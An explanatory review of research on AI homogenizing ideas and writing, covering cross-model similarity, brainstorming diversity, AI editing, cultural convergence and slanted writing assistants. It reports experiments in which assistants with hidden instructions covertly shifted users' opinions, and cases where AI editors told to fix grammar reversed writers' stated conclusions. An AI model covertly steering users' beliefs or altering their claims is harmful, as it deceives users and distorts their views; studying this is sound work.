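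Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) examined the systems that supply the rewards in *Artificial Hivemind*. Developers usually can't have people rate every answer during training, so they use a second model, called a reward model, that has learned to predict the ratings. The researchers collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions and compared them with scores from six reward models. The scores matched human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. A reward model may therefore score one of several equally good answers higher for no good reason, and training would then teach the language model to repeat that answer. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, though, because any judges will agree less when the answers are similar in quality.

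This explains why one model repeats itself, but not fully why models from rival companies resemble each other. That resemblance matters because a group's members may use different models. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended questions to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of them, each of which answered every question 50 times. The average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

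The researchers suggest that the companies may share sources of training data, or that models may have been trained on text that other models generated. They did not test either explanation. Similar preferences among raters could also push separate companies' models towards the same answers.

### How strong the evidence for a "hivemind" is

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated questions score only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher than that, because they share a topic and some vocabulary.

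They therefore looked only at pairs of the original models' answers that answered the same question with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity was between 0.70 and 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' results, 61 percent of all pairs scored above 0.8, even under a setting meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the apparent repetition comes from answering the same question.

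Jiang and colleagues' best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. The answers seemed to form two clusters, one around a river and the other around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same request to 15 newer models and labelled what each answer compared time to. They found many more than two comparisons, but 80.5 percent of the answers included a river. Among answers from 43 of the older models, 90.2 percent included a river and only 3.3 percent included weaving. The two-cluster description was wrong, but the answers still varied little. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this example exaggerates how repetitive the models are in general.

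People might well have said "river" too, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus, but Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online and did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared chatbots with people and found that the chatbots' answers were more alike, even though a single chatbot's answers were about as creative as a typical person's. PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* adds that models from the same company were especially similar. Turning up the randomness increased variety but soon produced nonsense. Telling the chatbots to be bold made individual answers slightly more original, according to PsyPost, but did not make them less alike. Together, this study and Terwiesch and colleagues' comparison with the MBA students are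 better evidence than anything in *Artificial Hivemind* that models' answers vary less than people's.

### An experiment in which AI ideas added variety

Ashkinaze and colleagues found the opposite of most of these studies, and their experiment was larger than most. 844 volunteers submitted 3,414 creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Before writing each idea, they read and ranked a set of examples. In the comparison group, all six examples came from earlier participants. In other groups, some or many came from ChatGPT, either labelled as such or unlabelled.

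The researchers report the gain in diversity from many AI examples as Cliff's delta, which ranges from −1 to 1. It was 0.31 when they labelled the AI ideas and 0.26 when they did not. A delta of 0.31 means that the group with AI examples had the larger distance between ideas in about two out of three comparisons between the groups. Other measures of diversity also showed a gain. A few AI examples made little or no difference to diversity, and individual ideas were no more original in any group.

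Each new idea became an example for the next people in the same chain, so the researchers could also track how diversity changed. In the comparison group, ideas gradually became more alike. On a scale where 100 means no similarity, the distance between them fell by 0.39 points per step, or roughly 7 points over a chain of 20 people. Where people saw many AI examples, the distance rose very slightly, by 0.14 to 0.18 points per step. Ashkinaze and colleagues think that people were copying themes from one another and that the AI ideas interrupted this by introducing outside material.

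The comparison groups are a more likely reason for the difference from Anderson and colleagues' result than the model, since both experiments used GPT-3.5. In most of the other studies, people without AI worked independently, so they had no shared examples to make their ideas more alike. In this experiment, they had all read other participants' ideas. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the distance between ideas is 70 when people see no examples, 60 when they see one another's and 65 when they see a mixture of human and AI examples. AI then raises diversity from 60 to 65 in this experiment, but would lower it from 70 to 65 in one where the comparison group saw no examples. The real numbers might be quite different, since nobody in the experiment worked without examples.

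People also had less opportunity to rely on the AI. They couldn't ask it for more ideas or have it develop one, and they were told to submit an idea of their own. They learned how unusual each idea was after submitting it, which may have discouraged copying. Inventing uses for a tyre is also the sort of open-ended task in which de Rooij and Biskjaer found weaker homogenization.

The result is still more than an exception, because many people see AI ideas in much the same way, scattered among human ones in a discussion thread or on a team's whiteboard. A team whose members have started to repeat each other could reasonably ask a chatbot for a few suggestions. That reasoning wouldn't apply if each member consulted the chatbot privately before the meeting.

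### Whether newer models are more varied

Much of the evidence about users comes from studies that used weak models. Anderson and colleagues, Ashkinaze and colleagues, and Lee and Chung all used GPT-3.5, while Doshi and Hauser used GPT-4. Terwiesch and colleagues repeated their product task with later models and found that most produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4. The score in the table is one minus the average similarity, so a higher score means more diverse ideas.

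| Source of the ideas | Released | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| MBA students | n/a | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models combined | n/a | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | February 2025 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.752 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 0.682 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 0.680 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.585 |
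| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.495 |

The best models' ideas were almost as varied as the students', but newer models and those better at reasoning did not always produce more variety. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than GPT-4, which was a stronger model in most other ways. OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the newest models in the test, came last because it kept proposing desk organisers.

These scores may also overstate how varied the models' ideas are across users. The researchers asked for 100 ideas at a time, so a model could avoid repeating ideas already on its list. Separate users each start a new chat, where the model has no access to what it suggested to others. When the researchers imitated this by asking GPT-4o for a single idea in each of many separate chats, diversity fell sharply. A model that gives one person a varied list can therefore still give many people the same first suggestion.

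Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which answered each request afresh. Across 12 topics, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805. Jiang and colleagues had reported that it was typically above 0.8 for older models. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison could hide a small improvement, but newer models clearly still give similar answers. Rewording the request made the answers more varied, and a later section discusses how much that helps.

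The effect of using models from different companies is less clear. In Terwiesch and colleagues' test, a mixture of 25 ideas from each of four models was about as diverse as the students' ideas. Judging from the scores, two ideas from different companies' models were about 0.77 apart on average, almost the same as two students' ideas. Yet *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that spreading users across providers did not restore the diversity they had lost.

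How researchers asked for the ideas could explain part of this disagreement. Terwiesch and colleagues sampled from long lists, which include each model's less obvious ideas, while someone who asks for one or two ideas mostly gets the obvious ones. If different companies' models overlap mainly in their first suggestions, a manager could gain variety by collecting long lists from several of them, but ordinary users would gain much less by choosing different chatbots. No one seems to have tested this directly. The studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer pooled also stop in early 2026, so they can't show whether people who brainstorm with the latest models still produce more similar ideas.

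## Whether AI help changes what writers say or only how they say it

There would be much less reason to worry about AI and writing if the tools only polished prose. Someone who writes a letter to the council and then asks a chatbot to tidy it has already decided what to say. People have long given their drafts to secretaries and editors, and few think this narrows thought. Polishing can also be fairer to people who write awkwardly or in a second language, because readers may otherwise dismiss their ideas.

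Texts can resemble each other in style, argument or stance, and polishing should affect only the style. Suppose residents write to a council about closing the high street to cars. Their letters share a *style* if they use similar words and sentences, an *argument* if they give the same reason, for instance that shops will lose trade, and a *stance* if they take the same side. The council would learn much more from ten letters in one polished style that give ten different reasons, five on each side, than from ten letters in different styles that all oppose the closure because of lost trade.

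### How rewriting affects style

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi et al., 2025), which analyzed more than 880,000 texts. The researchers scored each text for complexity and measured the variance of the scores, which is high when some people write short, plain sentences and others write long ones full of rare words. Sourati says in *Is AI making everyone's writing the same?* (Medzerian, 2026), "The finding isn't that writing got simpler; what was reduced was the diversity."

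One part of the research follows stories on Reddit, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers over several years. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, variance began to fall in the stories and the news, and fell faster than before in the abstracts. Such trends are weak evidence about the cause. In the stories and abstracts, the amount of AI-written text in earlier months helped predict variance in later ones. It did not help predict variance in local news, the only source where variance dropped abruptly at the launch. Few local reporters can have been using ChatGPT in its first weeks, so something else may have contributed to that drop.

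The experimental part is better evidence, though no human writers took part. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and asked three models to rewrite them, for example by rephrasing the text or correcting its grammar. The variance of complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent. Variance uses squared distances, so the typical distance from the average fell by about 11 to 29 percent. Variance rose in one case, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, but chance could explain the increase.

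Rewriting also removed clues about the author. The researchers trained programs to guess people's age group, politics, personality and other traits from their writing, then tested the programs on AI rewrites of the same texts. For age group, the average score fell from 0.351 to 0.260. Random guessing would have scored 0.244, so the programs lost about 85 percent of their advantage over guessing. For political affiliation, they lost about 42 percent. The rewrites tended to make authors look older, more liberal and more often male. However, the researchers trained the programs only on unedited writing, and training them on rewrites might recover some of the clues.

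### Whether the meaning survives

Sourati and colleagues conclude that the rewrites preserved the meaning of the originals. They compared each text with its rewrite using embedding similarity, and 87 percent of the scores were above 0.95. In one of their examples, a story's narrator struggles in a wooden chair with leather bindings around the wrists and ankles. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a more concise version, it kept the bindings, the chair and the struggle, so a reader would still recognise the scene, but it left out the leather, the wood, the wrists and the ankles.

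A similarity score shows that two texts have much the same subject and content, but it can miss a change in what the author claims. An essay arguing that self-driving cars are worth the risk may share most of its content with one arguing that they are not. Even AI models that read both versions can miss such changes. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, altered the strength of one claim in each of 80 passages, for example by changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four AI judges then decided whether the meaning was the same. They wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when another model had also reworded the rest of the passage.

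Kaliutau planted those changes, so the result is weak evidence of how often AI editors introduce them. A smaller check is more worrying because 20 of its 24 rewrites showed a possible change of meaning beyond the planted one, even though the model that reworded the passages had instructions to keep every claim and qualification.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested AI editing on 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021 about self-driving cars. Each student had revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared their revisions with the students' own. The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars.

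This happened to some extent even when the models had instructions to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku reversed the first claim, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and qualified the second, writing that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The model had also seen the expert's comments, which covered content as well as wording, so it had some reason to go beyond grammar. But according to Abdulhai and colleagues, the comments reduced the homogenizing effect. They present the changed conclusions as a qualitative finding, so it is unclear how many essays were affected.

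Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models used 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns and 40 to 87 percent more adjectives. Dedicated correction tools may be safer. *MixDetect* (2026), which tests a method for locating AI edits, reports that Grammarly's "Fix any mistakes" option altered people's writing only slightly. The claim that AI only polishes prose therefore looks sound for simple correction, but much less so for a chatbot asked to improve a draft.

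### When the AI writes the draft

Many people don't start with a finished text. The earlier experiment with essays on whether money leads to happiness shows what can happen when they leave more of the writing to AI. Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned 55 people to have access to a chatbot, GPT-4o mini, and 45 to write without AI. Of the 55 with access, 28 had the chatbot write little or none of their essay, and 27 relied on it heavily.

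The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9 percent higher among heavy AI users than among people who wrote without AI. If 30 percent of the unaided essays were neutral, for example, about 51 percent of the heavy users' essays would be. Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote without AI.

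The experiment randomized who had access to the chatbot, but people chose how much to use it, so heavy and light users may have differed from the start. Those with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write for them, and might have written neutral essays anyway. The light users' essays resembled those of people without AI, which could mean that light use is harmless or that people with clear opinions tend to use the chatbot lightly. Comparing everyone who had the chatbot with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem.

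In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political proposals, list their reasons and write a paragraph. A model then received, at random, only the rating, only the list of reasons or the whole paragraph, and wrote its own paragraph, which the person could edit. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing how each had been written, and judged what the writers were like and what they thought.

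The researchers measured how far the AI's version shifted these judgements, averaged over 20 scales that each ran from 0 to 100.

| What the model received | Average shift |
|---|---|
| A rating of agreement | 10.5 |
| A list of reasons | 10.2 |
| A full paragraph to improve | 6.0 |
| A full paragraph to rewrite | 4.8 |

Giving the model a list of reasons hardly reduced the shift, while giving it a full paragraph cut the shift roughly in half. Some of the 20 scales measure quality, such as how clear or informative a paragraph is, so the averages mix changes in what people seemed to think with changes in how well they expressed it.

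This explains much of why Sourati and colleagues found that meaning was preserved, while Abdulhai and colleagues found that stances changed. Sourati and colleagues gave models complete texts and measured overall similarity. In the essay experiment, some people gave the chatbot little more than the question, and a model cannot preserve an opinion it was never given. But starting from a finished draft only partly protects a writer's opinion, since the full paragraphs in Röttger and colleagues' experiment and the students' essays on self-driving cars also shifted.

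Heavy users in the essay experiment wrote more neutral essays, but Röttger and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction: AI help made people's political opinions look more extreme, by 4.5 points out of 100. The models in the second experiment were always given some indication of the person's opinion, even if it was only a number, and they argued for it more confidently than most people do. Someone who asks for an essay on money and happiness without giving an opinion leaves the model to weigh up both sides.

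AI help may change how readers see a writer without distorting the writer's views. People preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63 percent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Some may have been right, especially if they struggle to put their views into words. But most also said they would not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. They edited only 23 percent of the AI's paragraphs, usually not by much.

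### Fewer arguments on both sides

Even when AI help doesn't change writers' stances, it may reduce the number of different arguments they make. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,039 short essays from the New York Times series Room for Debate with essays by five companies' models on the same 195 questions. They counted an argument as unique if no other essay in its group made substantially the same one, and adjusted for group size. By this measure, 65.3 percent of the people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. In a comparison of longer essays, using 61 Boston Review forums, the figures were 78.6 percent for people and 18.4 percent for models.

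One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models produced essays in favor of keeping basic hygiene but giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers did too. Others wrote about advertisers who exploited social anxieties, cultures with different ideas of what is clean, and religious rituals of purification. The models' argument was reasonable, but a reader who saw only their essays would have read it five times and missed most of the other arguments.

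These figures probably exaggerate the difference between AI and ordinary writers. Newspapers and magazines invite contributors to a debate partly because they expect them to disagree, so a random group of people would probably have repeated each other more often. The models also wrote without a user to supply or reject ideas.

Kim and colleagues compared essays that shared a main argument. In essays by different people, 41.0 percent of the supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1 percent in essays that models wrote without guidance. In a test closer to everyday use, the researchers gave each model a particular writer's main argument, background and tone and asked for an essay from that person's point of view. Even then, when a single model wrote for different people, only 18.4 percent of the supporting points were unique. People who choose their own conclusion and have an AI model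 argue for it may therefore end up with much the same reasons as others who chose that conclusion.

The kinds of reasons also differed. People more often pointed to particular cases, such as the flood damage from Hurricane Sandy, or to specific measures, such as bicycle lanes separated from traffic. The models' reasons were more often based on unnamed research and broad principles. On questions with two clear sides, 63.4 percent of the models' essays had a strong stance, compared with 76.1 percent of the people's essays.

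A model can represent both sides fairly and still leave out many of the arguments. When Kim and colleagues asked models for essays that differed as much as possible, 49.6 percent of the essays supported the proposal under debate, compared with 49.7 percent of those written by people. Yet each model typically produced only about half of the distinct main arguments that people had made. All five models together produced 73.9 percent, but they were much more likely to miss an argument that only one person had made. Checking a chatbot for political bias would not reveal these omissions. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) point out in *Narrowing the Horizon* that research on whose opinions models express usually measures which way the models lean, not how many topics they bring up.

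Training methods may encourage models to use common arguments. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including two reward models trained on human preferences, and all six tended to score essays with common arguments above essays with unusual ones. Common arguments may sometimes deserve the higher score, since an argument can be rare because it is weak.

### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

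AI help can also make one group of people write more like another. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and then an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words at a time. Both groups wrote faster with the assistant, which supplied 53 percent of the text in the Indians' essays and 42 percent in the Americans'.

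The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 when neither used the assistant and 0.54 when both did. To find out whose writing had changed, Agarwal and colleagues compared people who had used the assistant with people from the other country who had not. Indians with AI wrote more like unaided Americans (d = 0.22), and Americans with AI wrote more like unaided Indians, but by less (d = 0.12). Both effects are small, and the researchers treated thousands of pairs of essays as separate observations although only 118 people took part. The assistant's suggestions strengthen the case that the shift was in a Western direction. The first food it proposed was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

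Most Indian writers ignored those first proposals. Five of the 36 with the assistant wrote about Christmas, about the same proportion as the three of 24 without it. Three writers with the assistant chose sushi, which nobody chose without it, but that is too few to prove much. The assistant seems to have influenced what people wrote about less than how they described it.

Two essays about Diwali, by different people, illustrate this. The one written without AI describes worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps, worshipping cows, and setting off firecrackers and eating sweets for at least four days. The one written with AI mentions lamps, fireworks and a traditional breakfast, but also describes Diwali as a time for family gatherings, "joyous celebrations", new clothes and gifts, "filled with happiness and warmth". Much of that could also describe Christmas. Nothing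 in the essay is false, and its author may be less religious, but Agarwal and colleagues noticed similar losses of detail in other essays about festivals and food.

Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence. The assistant reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups, and the reduction among Indians could have been due to chance. The emails also converged, even though they contained no dishes or festivals to reveal where the writer lived. A program could tell Indian emails from American ones 82.9 percent of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60 percent when they used the assistant.

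Suggestions can affect an essay's content even when the writer doesn't accept them. When the person who wrote about Diwali with AI typed "Di", the assistant completed the word and added "because of", leaving the writer to come up with a reason. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about social media with an opinionated assistant. When the assistant's suggestions raised a topic, the finished essay was more likely to cover it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Some writers may have been about to raise the topic anyway, since the assistant based its suggestions on what they had already typed.

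## Whether writing with AI changes what people believe, and whether they notice

A change in what people write with AI is weak evidence of a change in what they believe. A resident can write to the council in favour of a car-free high street, for example, and still vote against it. To measure belief, researchers have to ask people for their opinions separately after they finish writing.

Jakesch and colleagues ran the 2023 experiment that later studies build on. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the others had a GPT-3 assistant with a hidden instruction to explain either why social media was good or why it was bad. When a writer argued strongly for the opposite view, the model tended to continue the writer's argument, so the researchers inserted a second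 instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, 86 percent of the complete sentences that the assistant suggested supported the intended view.

Everyone then took a survey. Among people who had written alone, 35 percent said social media was good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinions the other way by about as much (d = 0.19). Both effects are small, and less than half the size of the effect on the posts (d = 0.5), so much of the change in what people wrote seems not to have carried over to their opinions.

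Jakesch and colleagues asked people only after the task what they had thought before it, in case stating an opinion beforehand made people feel bound by it. The remembered opinions leaned towards the assistant's side by 0.14 standard deviations. Random assignment should have given the groups similar opinions at the start, so some people had probably misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one, though chance may explain part of such a small difference.

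### Two further experiments

Some of the same researchers published a more thorough test in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), which reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

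In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second wrote with an assistant, running on GPT-3.5, that the researchers had set to favour testing. It suggested phrases of about 24 words, which people could accept by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without an assistant. In a survey afterwards, the researchers mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the study's purpose.

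On a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), people who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. That is about the difference we would see if nearly half the group had moved one step, for instance from "not sure" towards "yes". The assistant also moved opinions more than the list did, although both presented the same case.

The second experiment had 1,097 people and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The assistant used GPT-4 and leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, when one person began an essay with "In my view," the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. This time the researchers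 had recorded everyone's opinion weeks earlier instead of relying on memory. People who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not change their opinions.

In the first experiment, about 30 percent of the participants who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Because they chose to reject the suggestions, they may have differed from the control group from the start, but that difference probably made a shift harder to detect. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text, which suggests that those who accepted nothing tend to start further from its position.

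In both experiments, the researchers measured opinions only soon after the writing, so the results don't show how long the shift lasted.

### Whether people noticed

Roughly three-quarters of the people who used a slanted assistant in the newer experiments called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. Jakesch and colleagues had asked the same questions in 2023 and separated people who shared the assistant's opinion from those who didn't. That split is approximate because it relies on people's memories of their earlier opinions.

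| | Assistant shared the writer's opinion | Assistant opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant inspired or changed their argument | 34% | about 20% |

People were worst at spotting a slant that matched their own. Even when the assistant argued against their views, more than half agreed that it was "reasonable and balanced". But that is a poor question because it asks about two things at once. The claim about the Eighth Amendment is a reasonable argument, so someone might agree without thinking the assistant was balanced.

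The denials of influence are harder to interpret. In the 2023 experiment, the favourable assistant raised the share of people who called social media good by 10 percentage points, which could happen if only 10 people in 100 changed their answer. At least 20 in 100 said that the assistant had affected their argument, so everyone who denied it could have been right. That is less plausible in the newer experiments. If each person who shifted moved by one point, almost half the group must have shifted, yet most of the group denied any influence. The denials could then all be correct only if nearly everyone who didn't deny it had shifted. They could also all be correct if fewer people shifted, but each moved by two points or more.

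Bhat and colleagues' interviews help explain how people can sincerely deny that an AI assistant influenced them and still be wrong. The researchers replayed each person's writing session and asked what the person had been thinking at each suggestion. One writer said that the assistant had had no influence "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Someone who checks whether each suggestion is true can still miss a slant in which true points the assistant suggests. Some of the 19 participants did notice the slant. One remarked on how positive the suggestions were and resolved not to use them.

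### Warnings before and after writing

In the second of the newer experiments, the researchers told people that the assistant was biased, some before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

That may be slightly too strong. The experiment divided 1,097 people among four groups, who wrote alone, got a warning, got a debriefing or got neither. If the groups were equal, each had about 270 people. That is probably enough to show that a warning doesn't eliminate the shift, but the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter. Williams-Ceci was more careful when she told Dolan that the information "didn't reliably reduce the extent of the influence".

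Science News compares the warning to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. That kind of notice doesn't indicate which way the suggestions lean, so people may not know what to correct for. But a more specific warning also failed when Röttger and colleagues repeated their experiment on political paragraphs with 669 new writers. Some writers first had to acknowledge a pop-up message, for instance that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They edited the AI's text no more often than people who saw no message, and preferred it to their own just as often. These results show what people were willing to put their name to, which may differ from what they believed.

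When Salvi and colleagues told shoppers afterward which books the chatbot had been promoting, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points. Most of those who had wanted the book still did. Someone who believes they chose freely has little reason to reconsider after learning that the adviser was biased.

### Why opinions might change

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her team had not designed the experiments to isolate a cause. The results still count against some explanations more than others.

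Reading the assistant's arguments in a list changed people's views less than writing with the assistant did, which suggests that people weren't simply convinced by good arguments. Jakesch and colleagues add that people's posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually. However, people can skim a list, while a suggestion appears exactly where they are looking, so some of the difference may come from how closely they read.

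A second possibility is that people persuade themselves by writing. Someone who has just written five sentences against social media may conclude that they must dislike it, which psychologists call self-perception. Or they may feel uncomfortable about writing something they don't believe, and change the belief to match. Self-persuasion would explain why co-writing has more effect than reading. It doesn't easily explain why people who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted, unless the suggestions changed the sentences they wrote themselves.

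Bhat and colleagues found a sign of that in the finished essays, where suggested topics tended to appear. Even in text that writers composed without accepting any suggestions, the odds that a topic appeared were 1.65 times as high after a suggestion about it, which would raise a 20 percent chance to 29 percent. However, their 1,291 sessions come from the 2023 experiment, so this is a closer look at the same people and doesn't confirm the result a second time.

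The suggestions may also crowd out a writer's own arguments. In those sessions, suggestions were on the screen for about 110 of the 250 seconds that people spent writing. Bhat and colleagues calculated that suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds during the ordinary pauses of people who wrote alone. People probably spent the other 40 or so seconds reading and judging the suggestions. That also explains why the assistant supplied 31 percent of the average essay but saved only 7.5 percent of the time. One writer said that after seeing a critical suggestion, "I started thinking less about the pros". A writer in that position would then think mainly of the cons when a survey asked for an overall verdict.

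Crowding out could affect even people who reject every suggestion, since they still have to read each one. But in the interviews, two writers who disagreed with the assistant felt provoked into arguing against it, which should have brought more of their own arguments to mind. Researchers could test for crowding out directly by asking people, after they finish writing, to list every argument they can think of on either side.

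Finally, people may take a suggestion as the normal or expert thing to say. In the 2023 experiment, 84 percent of people whose opinion the assistant shared said it was knowledgeable and had expertise. Only 15 percent of those it contradicted said it lacked knowledge and expertise. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees described suggestions as "more like a default", and two began to accept them without reading to the end. But Jakesch and colleagues found little sign in participants' comments that they felt obliged to go along with the assistant.

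The failed warnings are another reason to doubt this last explanation. Learning that an adviser is biased should weaken its authority, so if authority were the main cause, the warnings should have reduced the shift. Crowding out and self-persuasion fit the results better, because a warning doesn't supply the arguments a writer never thought of or change what the writer has already written. Both could easily operate together.

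### Whether the results hold outside the experiments

Participants in the 2023 experiment came from an online panel and earned $1.50 for a task of about six minutes, so some may have accepted suggestions just to finish. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistant shifted the posts of people who took less than 160 seconds by 0.38, and those of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20. Hurrying therefore exaggerated the effect on writing but doesn't account for all of it.

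People may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, though only about 14 percent guessed that the 2023 study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. The warnings are better evidence against this objection, because someone who wanted to please the researchers and had just heard that the assistant was biased would presumably try to show that it hadn't fooled them. It is harder to rule out that people matched their survey answers to what they had written a few minutes earlier simply to be consistent, and went back to their old opinions by the evening.

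One experiment suggests that such shifts can last. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly either favourable towards it or balanced. Those who talked to the favourable chatbot were afterwards 0.17 standard deviations more positive about social media than those who talked to the balanced one, close to the 0.22 that Jakesch and colleagues found for co-writing on the same subject. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.10.

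That was a side test, and the main experiment is the best evidence that covert influence in everyday use is weak. For eight weeks, 3,160 registered voters used a chatbot for whatever they liked. For some of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, another group had a single open argument with a chatbot, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found roughly the same shift from autocomplete, though on different topics and with different questions.

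The secret campaign failed partly because the chatbot rarely brought up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The arguments also had little effect on the people who did receive them, since a passing remark in a conversation about something else gives a person little to think about. Velez and colleagues estimate that receiving at least one argument moved people's views by about 0.07 standard deviations.

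Co-writing differs on this point, because someone who writes an essay about the death penalty with a slanted assistant is already thinking about it and gets a suggestion about it at nearly every pause. So the field experiment doesn't contradict the co-writing results, but it limits how much they imply. Most of what people write with AI has nothing to do with politics. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic, in which under 6 percent of US conversations with its chatbot, Claude, touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

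Some people in the secret campaign also noticed a difference in the chatbot. On five-point scales, the group rated it about 0.13 points higher for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 points higher for bias than people with an unmodified chatbot did. Most probably noticed nothing, in many cases because there was nothing to notice. But even this restrained campaign made people slightly less willing to go on using the chatbot, which is a drawback for the company running it, and a more forceful campaign would be easier to detect.

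### Slants that nobody requested

In all of these experiments, the researchers created the slant on purpose. Ordinary assistants have similar slants on some subjects but not others. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 3,916 forms of request from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. They ran a large sample of the resulting requests through eight models that were current in late 2024.

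On 111 of the 212 issues, most of the texts by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini took the same side, although nobody had asked it to take one. Few people would object to some of these positions, such as its opposition to domestic violence, but excluding the 25 issues that concern crime or hateful ideologies still leaves at least 86. For example, the model consistently favoured cutting carbon emissions and using gender-inclusive language, which divide American voters. On 20 issues for which the researchers had polling from a voting-advice website, all the models they compared were generally closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. The models also resembled each other closely, so a user who switched models would usually find the same slant.

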